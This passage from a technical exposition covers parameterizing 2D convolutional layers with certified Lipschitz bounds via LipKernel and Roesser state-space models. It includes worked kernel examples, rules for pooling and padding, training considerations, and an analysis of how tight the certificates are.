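A general two-dimensional system is stable if its Lyapunov inequality has a block-diagonal solution. In *Stability and the Matrix Lyapunov Equation for Discrete 2-Dimensional Systems*, Anderson, Agathoklis and colleagues (1986) showed that some stable systems have no such solution, disproving a long-standing conjecture. No formula for such a solution can therefore cover all stable systems. Where a solution exists, finding it may require a numerical procedure. Agathoklis, Jury and Mansour (1989) developed four such algorithms in *The discrete-time strictly bounded-real lemma and the computation of positive definite solutions*.

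Convolutions avoid the difficulty because their Roesser matrices have $A_{21}=0$ and nilpotent $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$. A block-diagonal solution therefore always exists and can be computed with two short sums.

### Solving for the two storage matrices

The state $x_2$ is a shift register along the row and does not depend on $x_1$. The lower right block of the condition therefore contains only $T_2$:

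$$T_2-A_{22}T_2A_{22}^\top-B_2X_-^{-1}B_2^\top\succ0.$$

This is the one-dimensional condition for a register of $r_2$ pixels, so the same sum as before solves it for any free matrix $H_2$:

$$T_2=\sum_{k=0}^{r_2-1}A_{22}^k\big(B_2X_-^{-1}B_2^\top+H_2^\top H_2+\varepsilon I\big)(A_{22}^\top)^k.$$

To find $T_1$, collect the freely chosen kernel rows in $R=\begin{bmatrix}A_{12}&B_1\end{bmatrix}$. Let $F_{\text{row}}$ be the matrix $F$ of the row register alone:

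$$F_{\text{row}}=\begin{bmatrix}P_2-A_{22}^\top P_2A_{22}&-A_{22}^\top P_2B_2\\-B_2^\top P_2A_{22}&X_--B_2^\top P_2B_2\end{bmatrix}\succ0.$$

A Schur complement that eliminates the $x_2$ block from the full condition leaves

$$T_1-A_{11}T_1A_{11}^\top-RF_{\text{row}}^{-1}R^\top\succ0.$$

The LipKernel paper writes the last term as a longer expression in $T_2$, and the matrix inversion lemma shortens it to this form. The inequality is again a one-dimensional Lyapunov condition with a nilpotent matrix, so

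$$T_1=\sum_{k=0}^{r_1-1}A_{11}^k\big(RF_{\text{row}}^{-1}R^\top+H_1^\top H_1+\varepsilon I\big)(A_{11}^\top)^k$$

solves it for any free matrix $H_1$.

The formula works however large the weights in $R$ are. Large weights make $T_1$ large and $P_1$ small, which puts less weight on the unfinished outputs in $x_1$, and the layer later passes a smaller gain matrix to the next one.

### The multiplier and kernel row 0

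With both storage matrices known, $F$ has the blocks

$$F_1=P_1-A_{11}^\top P_1A_{11},\qquad F_{12}=-A_{11}^\top P_1R,\qquad F_2=F_{\text{row}}-R^\top P_1R.$$

The unknown part of the kernel is row 0, $\widehat C_2=\begin{bmatrix}C_2&D\end{bmatrix}$. Write the multiplier as $\Lambda=\Gamma^{-1}$ with a positive diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. (The one-dimensional layer used $\Lambda=\Gamma^2$, and code that mixes the two conventions produces invalid certificates.) Schur complements and a multiplication by $\Gamma$ from both sides turn the layer inequality into

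$$2\Gamma-J-\Gamma X\Gamma-(\widehat C_2-C_1F_1^{-1}F_{12})\,S^{-1}(\widehat C_2-C_1F_1^{-1}F_{12})^\top\succeq0,$$

with $J=C_1F_1^{-1}C_1^\top$ and $S=F_2-F_{12}^\top F_1^{-1}F_{12}$.

The term $J$ has no counterpart in one dimension. It appears because the layer adds the unfinished outputs in $x_1$ to its current output with a fixed weight, $C_1=\begin{bmatrix}0&I\end{bmatrix}$. The inequality has a solution only if $2\Gamma-J$ is positive definite, so $\Gamma$ is no longer free. LipKernel sets its diagonal entries to

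$$\gamma_i=\varepsilon+\delta_i^2+\frac12\sum_j|J_{ij}|\frac{q_j}{q_i}$$

with free numbers $\delta_i$ and positive numbers $q_i$.

The proof uses diagonal dominance. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(q)^{-1}(2\Gamma-J)\,\mathrm{diag}(q)$ has the same eigenvalues as $2\Gamma-J$. In each row, its diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries by $2\varepsilon+2\delta_i^2$, so every eigenvalue is at least $2\varepsilon$ by Gershgorin's circle theorem.

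The paper allows any real $q_i$, but the argument fails if a ratio $q_j/q_i$ is negative. For $J=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{bmatrix}$ and $q=(1,-1)$, the formula gives $\gamma_i$ close to 0.05, so $2\Gamma-J$ has negative diagonal entries. Writing $q_i$ as an exponential keeps the ratios positive.

The last step resembles the one-dimensional layer. Factor $2\Gamma-J=L_\Gamma^\top L_\Gamma$ and $S=L_F^\top L_F$, take $U$ and $V$ with $U^\top U+V^\top V=I$ from the Cayley transform, and set

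$$\widehat C_2=C_1F_1^{-1}F_{12}-L_\Gamma^\top V^\top L_F,\qquad L=UL_\Gamma\Gamma^{-1},\qquad X=L^\top L.$$

Then $\Gamma X\Gamma=L_\Gamma^\top U^\top UL_\Gamma$, and the term with $S^{-1}$ equals $L_\Gamma^\top V^\top VL_\Gamma$. Their sum is $L_\Gamma^\top L_\Gamma=2\Gamma-J$, so the layer inequality holds with equality.

### The algorithm

The layer receives $X_-=L_-^\top L_-$ from the layer before it, or $X_-=\rho^2I$ at the network's input.

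1. Read $A_{12}$ and $B_1$, which are kernel rows 1 to $r_1$, from the free parameters.
2. Compute $T_2$ from $X_-$ and $H_2$, invert it to get $P_2$, and form $F_{\text{row}}$.
3. Compute $T_1$ from $R$, $F_{\text{row}}$ and $H_1$, and invert it to get $P_1$.
4. Form $F_1$, $F_{12}$, $F_2$ and $S$, and take the upper triangular Cholesky factor $L_F$ of $S$.
5. Compute $J$, then the entries $\gamma_i$ of $\Gamma$, then the upper triangular factor $L_\Gamma$ of $2\Gamma-J$.
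6. Compute $U$ and $V$ from $Y$ and $Z$ by the Cayley transform.
7. Compute $\begin{bmatrix}C_2&D\end{bmatrix}$, which is kernel row 0.
8. Place $A_{12}$, $B_1$, $C_2$ and $D$ in one array, run the ordinary convolution with it, and hand $L$ to the next layer.

Assembling the whole layer inequality from the results is a useful test of an implementation. The inequality holds with equality, so its matrix has $c_{\text{out}}$ eigenvalues that are zero up to rounding. An eigenvalue of $-0.1$ means the code has an error.

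With a stride of 2 or more, the state-space model can force some entries of $A_{12}$ and $B_1$ to be zero. The derivation allows any $A_{12}$ and $B_1$, so the code can fix those entries at zero and train the rest. $X_-$ has the same block-diagonal form as when certifying a strided layer.

A dilated layer that skips one pixel between kernel entries filters four interleaved images separately, each with the small kernel. The algorithm can therefore build the small kernel, and the gain matrices that certify it also certify the dilated layer. Building the equivalent larger kernel directly would not work, because it needs zeros in row 0 and the Cayley step does not produce them.

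### How many free numbers a layer has

A 3×3 kernel from 64 to 64 channels has 36,864 entries. The formula computes them from 73,856 free numbers, not counting the bias:

| Free parameters | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| $A_{12}$ and $B_1$ | 128×192 together | 24,576 |
| $Z$ | 192×64 | 12,288 |
| $H_1$ and $H_2$ | 128×128 each | 32,768 |
| $Y$ | 64×64 | 4,096 |
| $\delta$ and $q$ | 64 each | 128 |

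The entries of $A_{12}$ and $B_1$ are kernel weights, and $Z$ has as many entries as row 0 has weights. The other 36,992 numbers set the storage matrices, the multiplier and the outgoing gain, which also rescale row 0. Many of these numbers are redundant, because $H_1$ and $H_2$ enter only through $H_1^\top H_1$ and $H_2^\top H_2$, and $Y$ only through $Y-Y^\top$. For a square kernel with $c$ input and $c$ output channels, the total is $(3r^2+2r+2)c^2+2c$, compared with $(r+1)^2c^2$ kernel entries. The ratio is about 2 for a 3×3 kernel and approaches 3 as the kernel size grows.

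The count depends on correcting an error in the paper's Theorem 18, which states this construction. The theorem gives $Z$ only $c_{\text{in}}$ rows, or 64 here. $V$ has as many rows as $Z$, but $L_F$ has 192, so the product $V^\top L_F$ would be undefined. $Z$ needs $c_{\text{in}}(r_2+1)$ rows, the size given for the corresponding matrix in Theorem 19, which covers layers with maximum pooling. The error appears in both the first version by Pauli and colleagues, from 2024, and the 2026 revision. With the printed size, the count would be 65,664.

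### A 2×2 kernel computed by hand

Suppose a layer has one channel, $X_-=1$ and $\varepsilon$ near 0, and training gives $K[1,0]=K[1,1]=1/2$, so $R=(1/2,\,1/2)$. For a 2×2 kernel, $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$ are zero, and each sum has one term.

With $H_2=1$, $T_2=1+1=2$ and $P_2=1/2$, so $F_{\text{row}}=\tfrac12I$. Then $RF_{\text{row}}^{-1}R^\top=1$, and with $H_1=1$ the second sum gives $T_1=2$ and $P_1=1/2$. The blocks of $F$ are

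$$F_1=\frac12,\qquad F_{12}=0,\qquad F_2=S=\frac18\begin{bmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{bmatrix}.$$

The fixed weight $C_1=1$ gives $J=2$, so $\gamma=1+\delta^2$. Choosing $\delta=1$ gives $\gamma=2$, $\Lambda=1/2$ and $L_\Gamma=\sqrt2$.

For the Cayley transform, take $Y=0$ and $Z=(-1/\sqrt3,\,0)^\top$. The result is $U=1/2$ and $V=(-\sqrt3/2,\,0)^\top$. The upper triangular factor of $S$ has first row $(\sqrt{3/8},\,-\sqrt{1/24})$, and $-L_\Gamma V^\top L_F$ becomes $(3/4,\,-1/4)$. The finished kernel and outgoing gain are

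$$\begin{bmatrix}K[0,0]&K[0,1]\\K[1,0]&K[1,1]\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1/4&3/4\\1/2&1/2\end{bmatrix},\qquad X=\Big(\frac12\cdot\sqrt2\cdot\frac12\Big)^2=\frac18.$$

The layer inequality for these numbers is

$$\frac18\begin{bmatrix}4&0&0&-4\\0&3&-1&-3\\0&-1&3&1\\-4&-3&1&7\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

Its quadratic form in $(\Delta x_1,\Delta x_2,\Delta u,\Delta y)$ is a sum of squares:

$$\tfrac18\big[4(\Delta x_1-\Delta y)^2+2(\Delta x_2-\Delta y)^2+2\Delta u^2+(\Delta x_2-\Delta y-\Delta u)^2\big].$$

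It is never negative, and it is zero at $(1,1,0,1)$, so the matrix has the expected zero eigenvalue.

The certified amplification of the layer is $1/\sqrt X=\sqrt8\approx2.83$. The largest response of this filter over all spatial frequencies is $\sqrt{7/3}\approx1.53$, which large images approach. Other values of the free parameters give the same kernel with a better certificate:

| Free parameters | $\gamma$ | $X$ | Certified amplification |
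|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | 2 | 1/8 | 2.83 |
| Same $H_1$ and $H_2$, best $\gamma$ | 7/2 | 2/7 | 1.87 |
| $H_2=1/\sqrt3$, $H_1$ near 0, best $\gamma$ | 7/3 | 3/7 | 1.53 |

In the last row, the certificate equals the filter's true gain, so requiring $P$ to be block-diagonal does not loosen the bound for this kernel. As in one dimension, training reaches the better values only if they help reduce the loss.

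### Which layers the formula misses

The layer inequality with block-diagonal $P$ is sufficient but not necessary for a gain bound, so the formula cannot produce layers that satisfy the bound but fail the inequality. Whether a layer satisfies the inequality depends on its state-space realization, so running the recursion along the other direction could change which layers the formula can produce.

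The two sums exclude almost nothing else. As in one dimension, the derivation can be reversed for any kernel and any block-diagonal $P$ with $F\succ0$. The formula misses only choices whose slack in the condition for $T_1$ or $T_2$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in some direction.

That set is thin if $\varepsilon$ is small relative to $X_-^{-1}$, but the formula does not adjust $\varepsilon$ to the scale of $X_-$. Take one channel, $r_2=1$, $\rho=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. Then $X_-=10{,}000$ and $T_2\ge0.0001+0.001$, so $P_2$ is at most about 909. The row register can then hold at most 9% of the energy a pixel brings in, which unnecessarily restricts the kernel's left column of pixels. An $\varepsilon$ well below $1/\rho^2$ avoids this.

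The diagonal-dominance step is a more serious restriction. The inequality only needs a diagonal $\Gamma$ with $2\Gamma\succ J$, and the formula reaches a subset of these. With one or two channels, it reaches all of them up to the margin $\varepsilon$. With three or more, it can miss some because it ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries of $J$. For example, suppose $J$ is $3\times 3$ with 2 on the diagonal and $-1$ everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue is 3, so setting every $\gamma_i$ slightly above 1.5 is enough. But its absolute row sums are 4, so if all $\gamma_i$ are equal, the formula requires them to be more than 2 for any choice of the $q_i$.

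A larger $\gamma_i$ means a smaller $\Lambda$, which can loosen the certificate. With a single channel, the lower limit on $\gamma$ does not loosen it, because the best $\gamma$ is always at least $J$, twice the smallest allowed value. With $c$ channels, the absolute row sums can exceed the largest eigenvalue by a factor of up to $\sqrt c$, which is 8 for 64 channels, so the limit can exclude the best multiplier.

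### Other choices of γ

Pauli and colleagues mention two simpler rules. One sets all $q_i$ to 1. The other replaces the row sum by the largest eigenvalue of $J$. Neither is better for every $J$, as the smallest values they allow, ignoring $\varepsilon$, show:

| Rule | $J=\mathrm{diag}(8,2)$ | $J$ with 2 on the diagonal, $-1$ elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Half the absolute row sum | 4 and 1 | 2, 2, 2 |
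| Half the largest eigenvalue | 4 and 4 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |

The eigenvalue rule does not account for differences in scale between channels, and the row-sum rule does not account for cancellation between them. In the row-sum rule, changing the numbers $q_i$ can reduce the lower limit for one channel and raise it for another. For $J=\begin{bmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$, equal $q_i$ give the lower limits 2.5 and 1, while $q=(2,1)$ gives 2.25 and 1.5. The paper does not compare the rules in an experiment.

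Scaling $J$ before taking the eigenvalue would remove the restriction. With a positive diagonal matrix $E=\mathrm{diag}(e_1,\dots,e_c)$ and one free number $\delta$, set

$$\gamma_i=e_i\Big(\varepsilon+\delta^2+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\big(E^{-1/2}JE^{-1/2}\big)\Big).$$

This always gives $2\Gamma\succ J$. Setting $E=\Gamma$ in the formula recovers any diagonal $\Gamma$ with that property, up to a margin of size $\varepsilon$. The disadvantages are that each training step requires an eigenvalue computation and that the gradient is not unique when the two largest eigenvalues coincide.

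Absolute row sums take little compute and are common in this field. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of a weight matrix by the square root of such a sum, according to the formulas collected by Brau and colleagues. Pauli and colleagues took the version with $q$ from Araujo and co-authors' work on another such layer, called SLL.

### Work since LipKernel

The most direct extension, LipSSM by Yoshino and colleagues, handles only sequences. Its learned $A$ and $B$ cannot be used directly for image convolutions, which need exact shifts in $A_{11}$ and $A_{22}$, a zero $A_{21}$ and a block-diagonal $P$.

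*LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025) also bounds a whole network at once, using weights that depend recursively on one another and a parameterization based on Cholesky factors. Its convolutions are circular on an image of fixed height and width, so unlike the state-space model, it depends on image size.

A third option is to drop the formula and restrict the optimiser to allowed weights. Brau and colleagues describe methods that do this for orthogonal matrices, with each step following the curved set of allowed matrices. For convolution kernels, they know of no step that keeps the layer 1-Lipschitz, and they call the question open.

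## Assembling and training a whole network

Building a network means chaining the layer formulas, so that each layer's factor $L$ becomes the next layer's $L_-$, and adding rules for parts without weights, such as pooling.

### The two ends of the chain

The chain starts from $L_0=\rho I$. A free parameter in the first layer affects the weights of all later layers, so the gradient has to pass through the whole chain.

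The last layer of a classifier has no activation, and the chain must end with $X_l=I$. Its condition $X_--W^\top W\succeq0$ is the same as $WX_-^{-1}W^\top\preceq I$, which

$$W=V^\top L_-$$

satisfies, because $WX_-^{-1}W^\top=V^\top V=I-U^\top U$. $U$ and $V$ again come from the Cayley transform, but no layer follows, so the network has no use for $U$. Whatever $U^\top U$ contains is unused budget. If the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes, a $V$ with orthonormal columns avoids this waste.

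### Average pooling

Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each window of pixels with its mean, separately in each channel. If the four values in a 2×2 window change by $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, then

$$\Big(\frac{a+b+c+d}4\Big)^2\le\frac{a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2}4,$$

with equality when all four changes are the same. With a stride of 2 the windows share no pixels, so adding up over the image gives a Lipschitz constant of $\mu=1/2$. For other non-overlapping windows, Pauli and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that the constant is one over the square root of the number of entries.

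Averaging is linear, so $L$ can multiply the channels before or after it with the same result. The constant $\mu$ therefore holds for differences weighted by any gain matrix, and the layer before the pooling can pass on $L/\mu$ instead of $L$. The 2×2 kernel computed by hand in the previous section had an outgoing gain of $1/8$, which becomes $1/2$ if 2×2 average pooling follows it. If the next layer has a single output and no activation, its weight vector can then have norm 0.71 instead of 0.35.

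In their 2023 paper on one-dimensional layers, Pauli and colleagues instead correct at the start by dividing $\rho$ by the product of all the pooling constants. With two 2×2 poolings, the chain then begins with $4\rho I$. Either correction is valid alone, but applying both gives a network with bound $4\rho$.

Overlapping windows in average pooling use some pixels more than once. For windows of $p\times p$ pixels and stride $s$, *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) bounds the Lipschitz constant by $\lceil p/s\rceil/p$. For 3×3 windows with stride 2, the bound is $2/3$, while the true value for large images is $5/9$.

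### Maximum pooling

Maximum pooling keeps the largest value in each window. That value cannot change by more than the largest change in the window, so the operation is 1-Lipschitz if the windows don't overlap. If they overlap, one entry can change several outputs. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) derives how the constant then depends on the number of windows that share an entry. With 3×3 windows and stride 2, an entry can lie in four windows, and the constant is $\sqrt4=2$.

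Unlike averaging, maximum pooling doesn't work with every gain matrix. Take two channels and the gain matrix of the cosine network, which assigns the energy $(h_1-h_2)^2$ to a change $(h_1,h_2)$. Suppose both channels increase by 1 at one pixel of a window and stay the same at the others. This input change has zero energy. But if that pixel holds the maximum of channel 1 and another pixel holds the maximum of channel 2, both before and after the increase, the pooled output changes by $(1,0)$, which has energy 1. Averaging over a two-pixel window would change the output by $(1/2,1/2)$, which has zero energy.

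A diagonal gain matrix rules this out because each channel then has its own balance. However, it loses the information about directions. It can still represent how strongly each channel matters in later layers, but not that changes in two channels cancel, as they do in the cosine network.

The formula for a layer with maximum pooling sets the diagonal of $X$ directly. In LipKernel, Pauli and colleagues use

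$$X_{ii}=\frac{2\gamma_i-\eta_i}{\rho_p^2\gamma_i^2},\qquad\gamma_i=\tfrac12\eta_i+\omega_i^2,\qquad\eta_i=\varepsilon+\delta_i^2+\sum_j|J_{ij}|\frac{q_j}{q_i},$$

where $\rho_p$ is the pooling constant, $\omega_i$ is a new free number and the other symbols are those of the layer without pooling. For a given $\eta_i$, the gain is largest at $\omega_i^2=\eta_i/2$, where the activation adds no penalty. This is a sensible starting value, whereas $\omega_i=0$ makes $X$ singular.

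The formula can fail for first layers because it builds kernel row 0 from a matrix with $c_{\text{in}}(r_2+1)$ rows and $c_{\text{out}}$ orthonormal columns, and a matrix cannot have more orthonormal columns than rows. For example, a 3×3 layer from 3 colour channels to 64 would need 64 orthonormal columns with 9 entries each. Using $V$ from the ordinary Cayley transform instead works for any size, and the layer inequality still holds, though with some slack.

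### Flattening and padding

Between the convolutional and fully connected parts, the network stacks all pixels into one vector. The certificate for the convolutions weights every pixel with the same matrix $X$, so the vector's gain matrix is block diagonal, with one copy of $X$ per pixel.

One of the test networks in the LipKernel paper has two convolutions with stride 2, the second with 32 output channels, followed by fully connected layers of 100 and 10 neurons. If each convolution halves the height and width of a 32×32 image, the flattened vector entering the first fully connected layer has $8\cdot8\cdot32=2{,}048$ entries, and its gain matrix contains 64 copies of a 32×32 block. The software can multiply each group of 32 columns of $V^\top$ by $L$ without forming the large matrix.

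The repetition loses some information, since the gain matrix cannot reflect that the fully connected layer weights the centre of the image more heavily than the corners. The fully connected layer also ties the network to one image size, although the convolutions before it do not require a fixed size.

Zero padding needs no extra rule because it matches the zero starting state of the state-space model. The same kernel formula also covers circular padding and layers without padding.

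Padding that copies edge pixels, by contrast, has a Lipschitz constant of 2 on its own when the border is one pixel wide, because each corner value then appears four times. This padding is linear and treats all channels alike, so the rule for average pooling applies with $\mu=2$, and the layer before the padding passes on $L/2$.

### Weighting inputs and outputs

With other matrices at the two ends of the chain, $X_0=R$ and $X_l=Q$, Pauli and colleagues obtain the general bound

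$$\|f(u^a)-f(u^b)\|_Q\le\|u^a-u^b\|_R,$$

where $\|v\|_Q^2=v^\top Qv$, and for an image $\|\cdot\|_R^2$ is the sum of $v^\top Rv$ over all pixels. The first layer receives a factor of $R$, and the last becomes $W=L_Q^{-1}V^\top L_-$ with $Q=L_Q^\top L_Q$.

A user can choose $R$ to reflect the disturbances they expect. If a camera's blue channel is twice as noisy as the other two, setting $L_0=\rho\,\mathrm{diag}(1,1,\tfrac12)$ makes a blue disturbance of size 2 count as much as a red one of size 1. The bound on the network's sensitivity to blue is then half the bound for red or green.

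$Q$ can protect particular classes. For $R=\rho^2I$ and a diagonal $Q$ with entries $q_i$, the margin rule from the first section generalises so that a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ cannot reverse the order of classes $i$ and $j$ if their scores differ by more than $\varepsilon\rho\sqrt{1/q_i+1/q_j}$. If all entries are 1, the square root is the usual $\sqrt2$. If one class has entry 4 and the others 1, it falls to 1.12 for pairs that include that class. However, the formula for the last layer also halves that class's row of weights, so its score varies less and large margins are harder to reach.

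### The bound and the loss

In regression or control, $\rho$ limits what the network can represent. A network with $\rho=0.5$ cannot follow a cosine, whose slope reaches 1.

In classification, the value of $\rho$ matters only because the loss function depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing the last layer of a network with bound $\rho$ by $\rho$ gives a network with bound 1, the same predictions and the same certified radii.

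If two training images of different classes are at distance 2, the difference between the scores of those two classes can change by at most $2\sqrt2\,\rho$ from one image to the other, so with $\rho=1$ the two margins add up to at most 2.83. If the margins are equal, the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class) is at least 0.22 per image. With $\rho=4$ it can fall to 0.0035. At a small $\rho$, the loss stays large even for easy images, so training keeps increasing their margins, if necessary at the expense of hard images near the class boundary. At a large $\rho$, the easy images soon contribute almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on classifying the hard ones correctly with small margins.

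Two further numbers allow finer control. One subtracts an offset $\kappa$ from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature $\tau$ before computing the cross-entropy. For two classes and margin $m$, the loss becomes

$$\ln\big(1+e^{(\kappa-m)/\tau}\big).$$

With $\kappa=\sqrt2\,\rho\varepsilon$, an image certified exactly up to $\varepsilon$ counts as undecided. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ has the same effect as raising $\rho$, so training with $\rho=10$ and $\tau=1$ is equivalent to training with $\rho=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, and there is no need to tune both.

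As $\tau$ shrinks, $\tau$ times this loss approaches the hinge loss $\max(0,\kappa-m)$, which is zero for every image whose margin exceeds $\kappa$. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* combines a hinge term with an optimal transport term that pushes the average scores of the classes apart. Pauli and colleagues trained their heartbeat networks with plain cross-entropy and mentioned the hinge loss as a way to encourage robustness.

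### Activations

Besides ReLU, the slope condition covers leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. It also covers the sigmoid, but according to *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is $1/4$, so a network with three sigmoid layers can use at most $1/64$ of its Lipschitz budget. Multiplying the sigmoid by 4 fixes this.

ReLU erases changes in inactive channels, which makes it hard for a deep network to reach its bound. GroupSort only reorders the numbers within each small group of channels and so preserves their norm. Two facts about sorting supply the separate quadratic constraint it needs. Sorting two vectors never moves them further apart, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. For a group whose change is $v$ before sorting and $\Delta y$ after it, any $\lambda\ge0$ and any real $\gamma$ therefore satisfy

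$$\lambda\|\Delta y\|^2+\gamma\,(\mathbf 1^\top\Delta y)^2\le\lambda\|v\|^2+\gamma\,(\mathbf 1^\top v)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones.

In their 2024 paper on general architectures, Pauli and colleagues restrict the gain matrices around GroupSort to one block $\lambda I+\gamma\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ per group, each with its own $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. With 64 channels sorted in pairs, such a matrix has 64 free numbers, compared with 2,080 for the full matrix that ReLU allows. GroupSort avoids ReLU's loss of norm, but with these matrices the bound cannot account for cancellation between groups. LipKernel's formulas are for slope-restricted activations, and its experiments use ReLU. The last-layer formula also works for a fully connected GroupSort layer if the block matrix replaces $Q$.

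### Signs of trouble

The most common problem is a loss of accuracy at small $\rho$. On the heartbeat data, Pauli and colleagues report 94.7% test accuracy at $\rho=50$, close to the 94.9% of an unconstrained network, but 90.0% at $\rho=10$ and 84.8% at $\rho=5$. Since $\rho$ acts like a temperature, lowering $\tau$ should recover much of this loss, but it would also shrink the certified radii.

A wide gap between the certified bound and the largest amplification found on actual inputs can have more than one cause. In the same experiment, the networks trained with $\rho=50$ had an average certified bound of 45.3 from the semidefinite program and an empirical lower bound of 15.1. The certified bound is below 50 because training did not use the full Lipschitz bound it was allowed. The larger gap between 45.3 and 15.1 comes from looseness in the certificate, a search that missed the worst inputs,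 or both.

The third problem is numerical. A Cholesky factorisation fails, or the loss turns into "not a number", because a matrix that is positive definite on paper no longer is after rounding. Gain matrices can shrink from layer to layer, and this is often where the trouble starts. In a one-channel layer with two kernel entries, write $h=H^2+\varepsilon$. The second diagonal entry of $F$ is then $X_-$ times

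$$\frac{hX_-}{1+hX_-}.$$

For $X_-=10^{-4}$ and $h=10^{-3}$ this factor is $10^{-7}$, about the precision of 32-bit numbers, so the subtraction that produces the entry gives mostly rounding error. Using 64-bit numbers helps, as does multiplying $H^\top H+\varepsilon I$ by the typical size of $X_-^{-1}$. The scaling also removes the unnecessary restriction that a fixed $\varepsilon$ causes at large $\rho$.

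The factors passed between layers must also stay invertible. Pauli and colleagues report that the factors always were in their one-dimensional experiments. As a safeguard besides the exponentials in $\Gamma$, LipKernel suggests writing $L$ as the product of an orthogonal matrix, a positive diagonal matrix and another orthogonal matrix. The diagonal entries then need an upper limit, because $2\Lambda-X$ must remain positive semidefinite.

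### Plugging in other layers

The argument for the whole chain uses only that each layer is incrementally dissipative with respect to the gain matrices on its two sides, so any such layer fits. For the residual layer $y=u+W_2\sigma(W_1u+b_1)+b_2$, Pauli and colleagues give the condition

$$\begin{bmatrix}X_--X&-W_1^\top\Lambda-XW_2\\-\Lambda W_1-W_2^\top X&2\Lambda-W_2^\top XW_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0.$$

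This checks given weights. Training also requires a formula that always satisfies the condition, which LipSSM supplies for state-space layers on sequences.

Any 1-Lipschitz layer $g$, such as an orthogonal convolution, can be added to the network without a new formula. The network computes $y=g(L_-u)$, where $L_-$ multiplies the channels at each position, and passes $L=I$ to the next layer. The output difference is then at most $\|L_-\Delta u\|=\|\Delta u\|_{X_-}$, as the chain requires.

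If a network $f$ has a Lipschitz bound below $\mu$, the function $\mu u+f(u)$ is monotone, meaning that the inner product of a change in its input and the resulting change in its output is never negative. Pauli and colleagues note that this gives a way to build incrementally passive networks. Control engineers use incremental passivity to prove that feedback loops are stable.

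## How tight the bounds are

A layer formula can produce only networks whose semidefinite program certifies the chosen $\rho$. If the program overestimates a network's true Lipschitz constant by a factor of two, that constant is at most $\rho/2$. Nobody can measure the overestimate directly on a large network, because computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers, as *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) showed. Small examples can still show where the overestimate comes from.

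### One linear layer

For a linear convolution over a time series, the LMI gives the exact gain for signals of unlimited length. For a convolution over an image, its bound may be larger than the exact gain, because the storage matrix must be block-diagonal.

Gramlich and colleagues compared five methods on 100 random 3×3 kernels with one input channel, one output channel, and weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the redundant realization, which lists shared pixels twice, they restricted the LMI to states that inputs can reach.

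| Method | Holds for | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the unrolled (Toeplitz) matrix | One image size | Exact at that size |
| LipSDP on the unrolled layer | One image size | Same as the matrix norm |
| Roesser model, redundant realization | Every size | Apparently the exact limit for large images |
| Roesser model, compact realization | Every size | Larger |
| Fornasini–Marchesini model | Every size | Largest |

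All the averages lay roughly between 4.6 and 5.6, so even the loosest method was not far off. Computing time did not depend on image size for the three state-space methods. For LipSDP it grew with about the 11th power of the image's side length, so doubling the side length multiplies the time by about 2,000. For the matrix norm it grew with about the 8th power, so doubling multiplies the time by about 256. Gramlich and colleagues considered unrolling a poor choice above about 50×50 pixels, even for this single layer.

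They could not explain why the redundant realization did so well. A kernel with two rows and three columns shows how extra states can help:

$$K=\begin{bmatrix}1&2&1\\1&-2&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Row 0 of the kernel multiplies a constant row of pixels by 4 and an alternating row ($1,-1,1,\dots$) by 0. Row 1 does the opposite. Rows 0 and 1 multiply a wave of frequency $\omega$ along the row by $2(1+\cos\omega)$ and $2(1-\cos\omega)$, respectively. These factors add up to 4 at every frequency, so the true gain on large images is 4.

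In the compact realization, $x_1$ is a single number, the unfinished output from the row above, and $P_1$ is a single weight $p$. When a row alternates, its whole response goes into $x_1$, so the balance requires $\rho^2\ge16p$. When a row is constant, the current output is 4 plus whatever $x_1$ holds, and the LMI must allow for every value of $x_1$. The worst value is $4/(p-1)$, which requires

$$\rho^2\ge\frac{16p}{p-1}.$$

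The best compromise is $p=2$, which gives $\rho=\sqrt{32}\approx5.66$, 41% too high. No image produces the state responsible for this excess, because kernel row 1 maps constant rows to zero, so $x_1$ can never be constant along a row. A single weight cannot account for this. Carrying raw pixels down the columns instead of unfinished outputs also gives 5.66.

The redundant realization stores more. Let $u_0,u_1,u_2$ be the current pixel and the two to its left, and $w_0,w_1,w_2$ the pixels directly above them. Now $x_1$ contains $w_0$ and $w_1$ separately, and the storage functions can be

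$$V_1=4(w_0-w_1)^2,\qquad V_2=8u_1^2+2(u_1+u_2-w_1+w_2)^2.$$

$V_1$ is large for alternating rows and zero for constant ones, as the kernel requires. With $\rho=4$, the energy lost at each pixel is $(u_0-u_2+w_0-w_2)^2$, which is never negative, so the certificate proves the exact gain.

For a 2×2 kernel with one channel, the best single weight $p$ always does as well as a separate $p$ for each frequency, because the squared responses of the two kernel rows are linear in $\cos\omega$. This is why the certificate computed by hand for the 2×2 kernel could match the filter's true gain.

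Operator theory gives part of a general answer. Jim Agler proved in 1990 that every stable filter with two directions has some Roesser realization whose separate storage functions certify its exact gain, although that realization may need infinitely many states. Any looseness for a single image filter is therefore due to the realization. With three directions, as in video, this is no longer true. Take the filter

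$$z_1^{-2}+z_2^{-2}+z_3^{-2}-2\big(z_1^{-1}z_2^{-1}+z_1^{-1}z_3^{-1}+z_2^{-1}z_3^{-1}\big).$$

Its gain is 5, but a classical counterexample by Varopoulos and Kaijser implies that no realization can certify less than $3\sqrt3\approx5.20$.

### The size of the image

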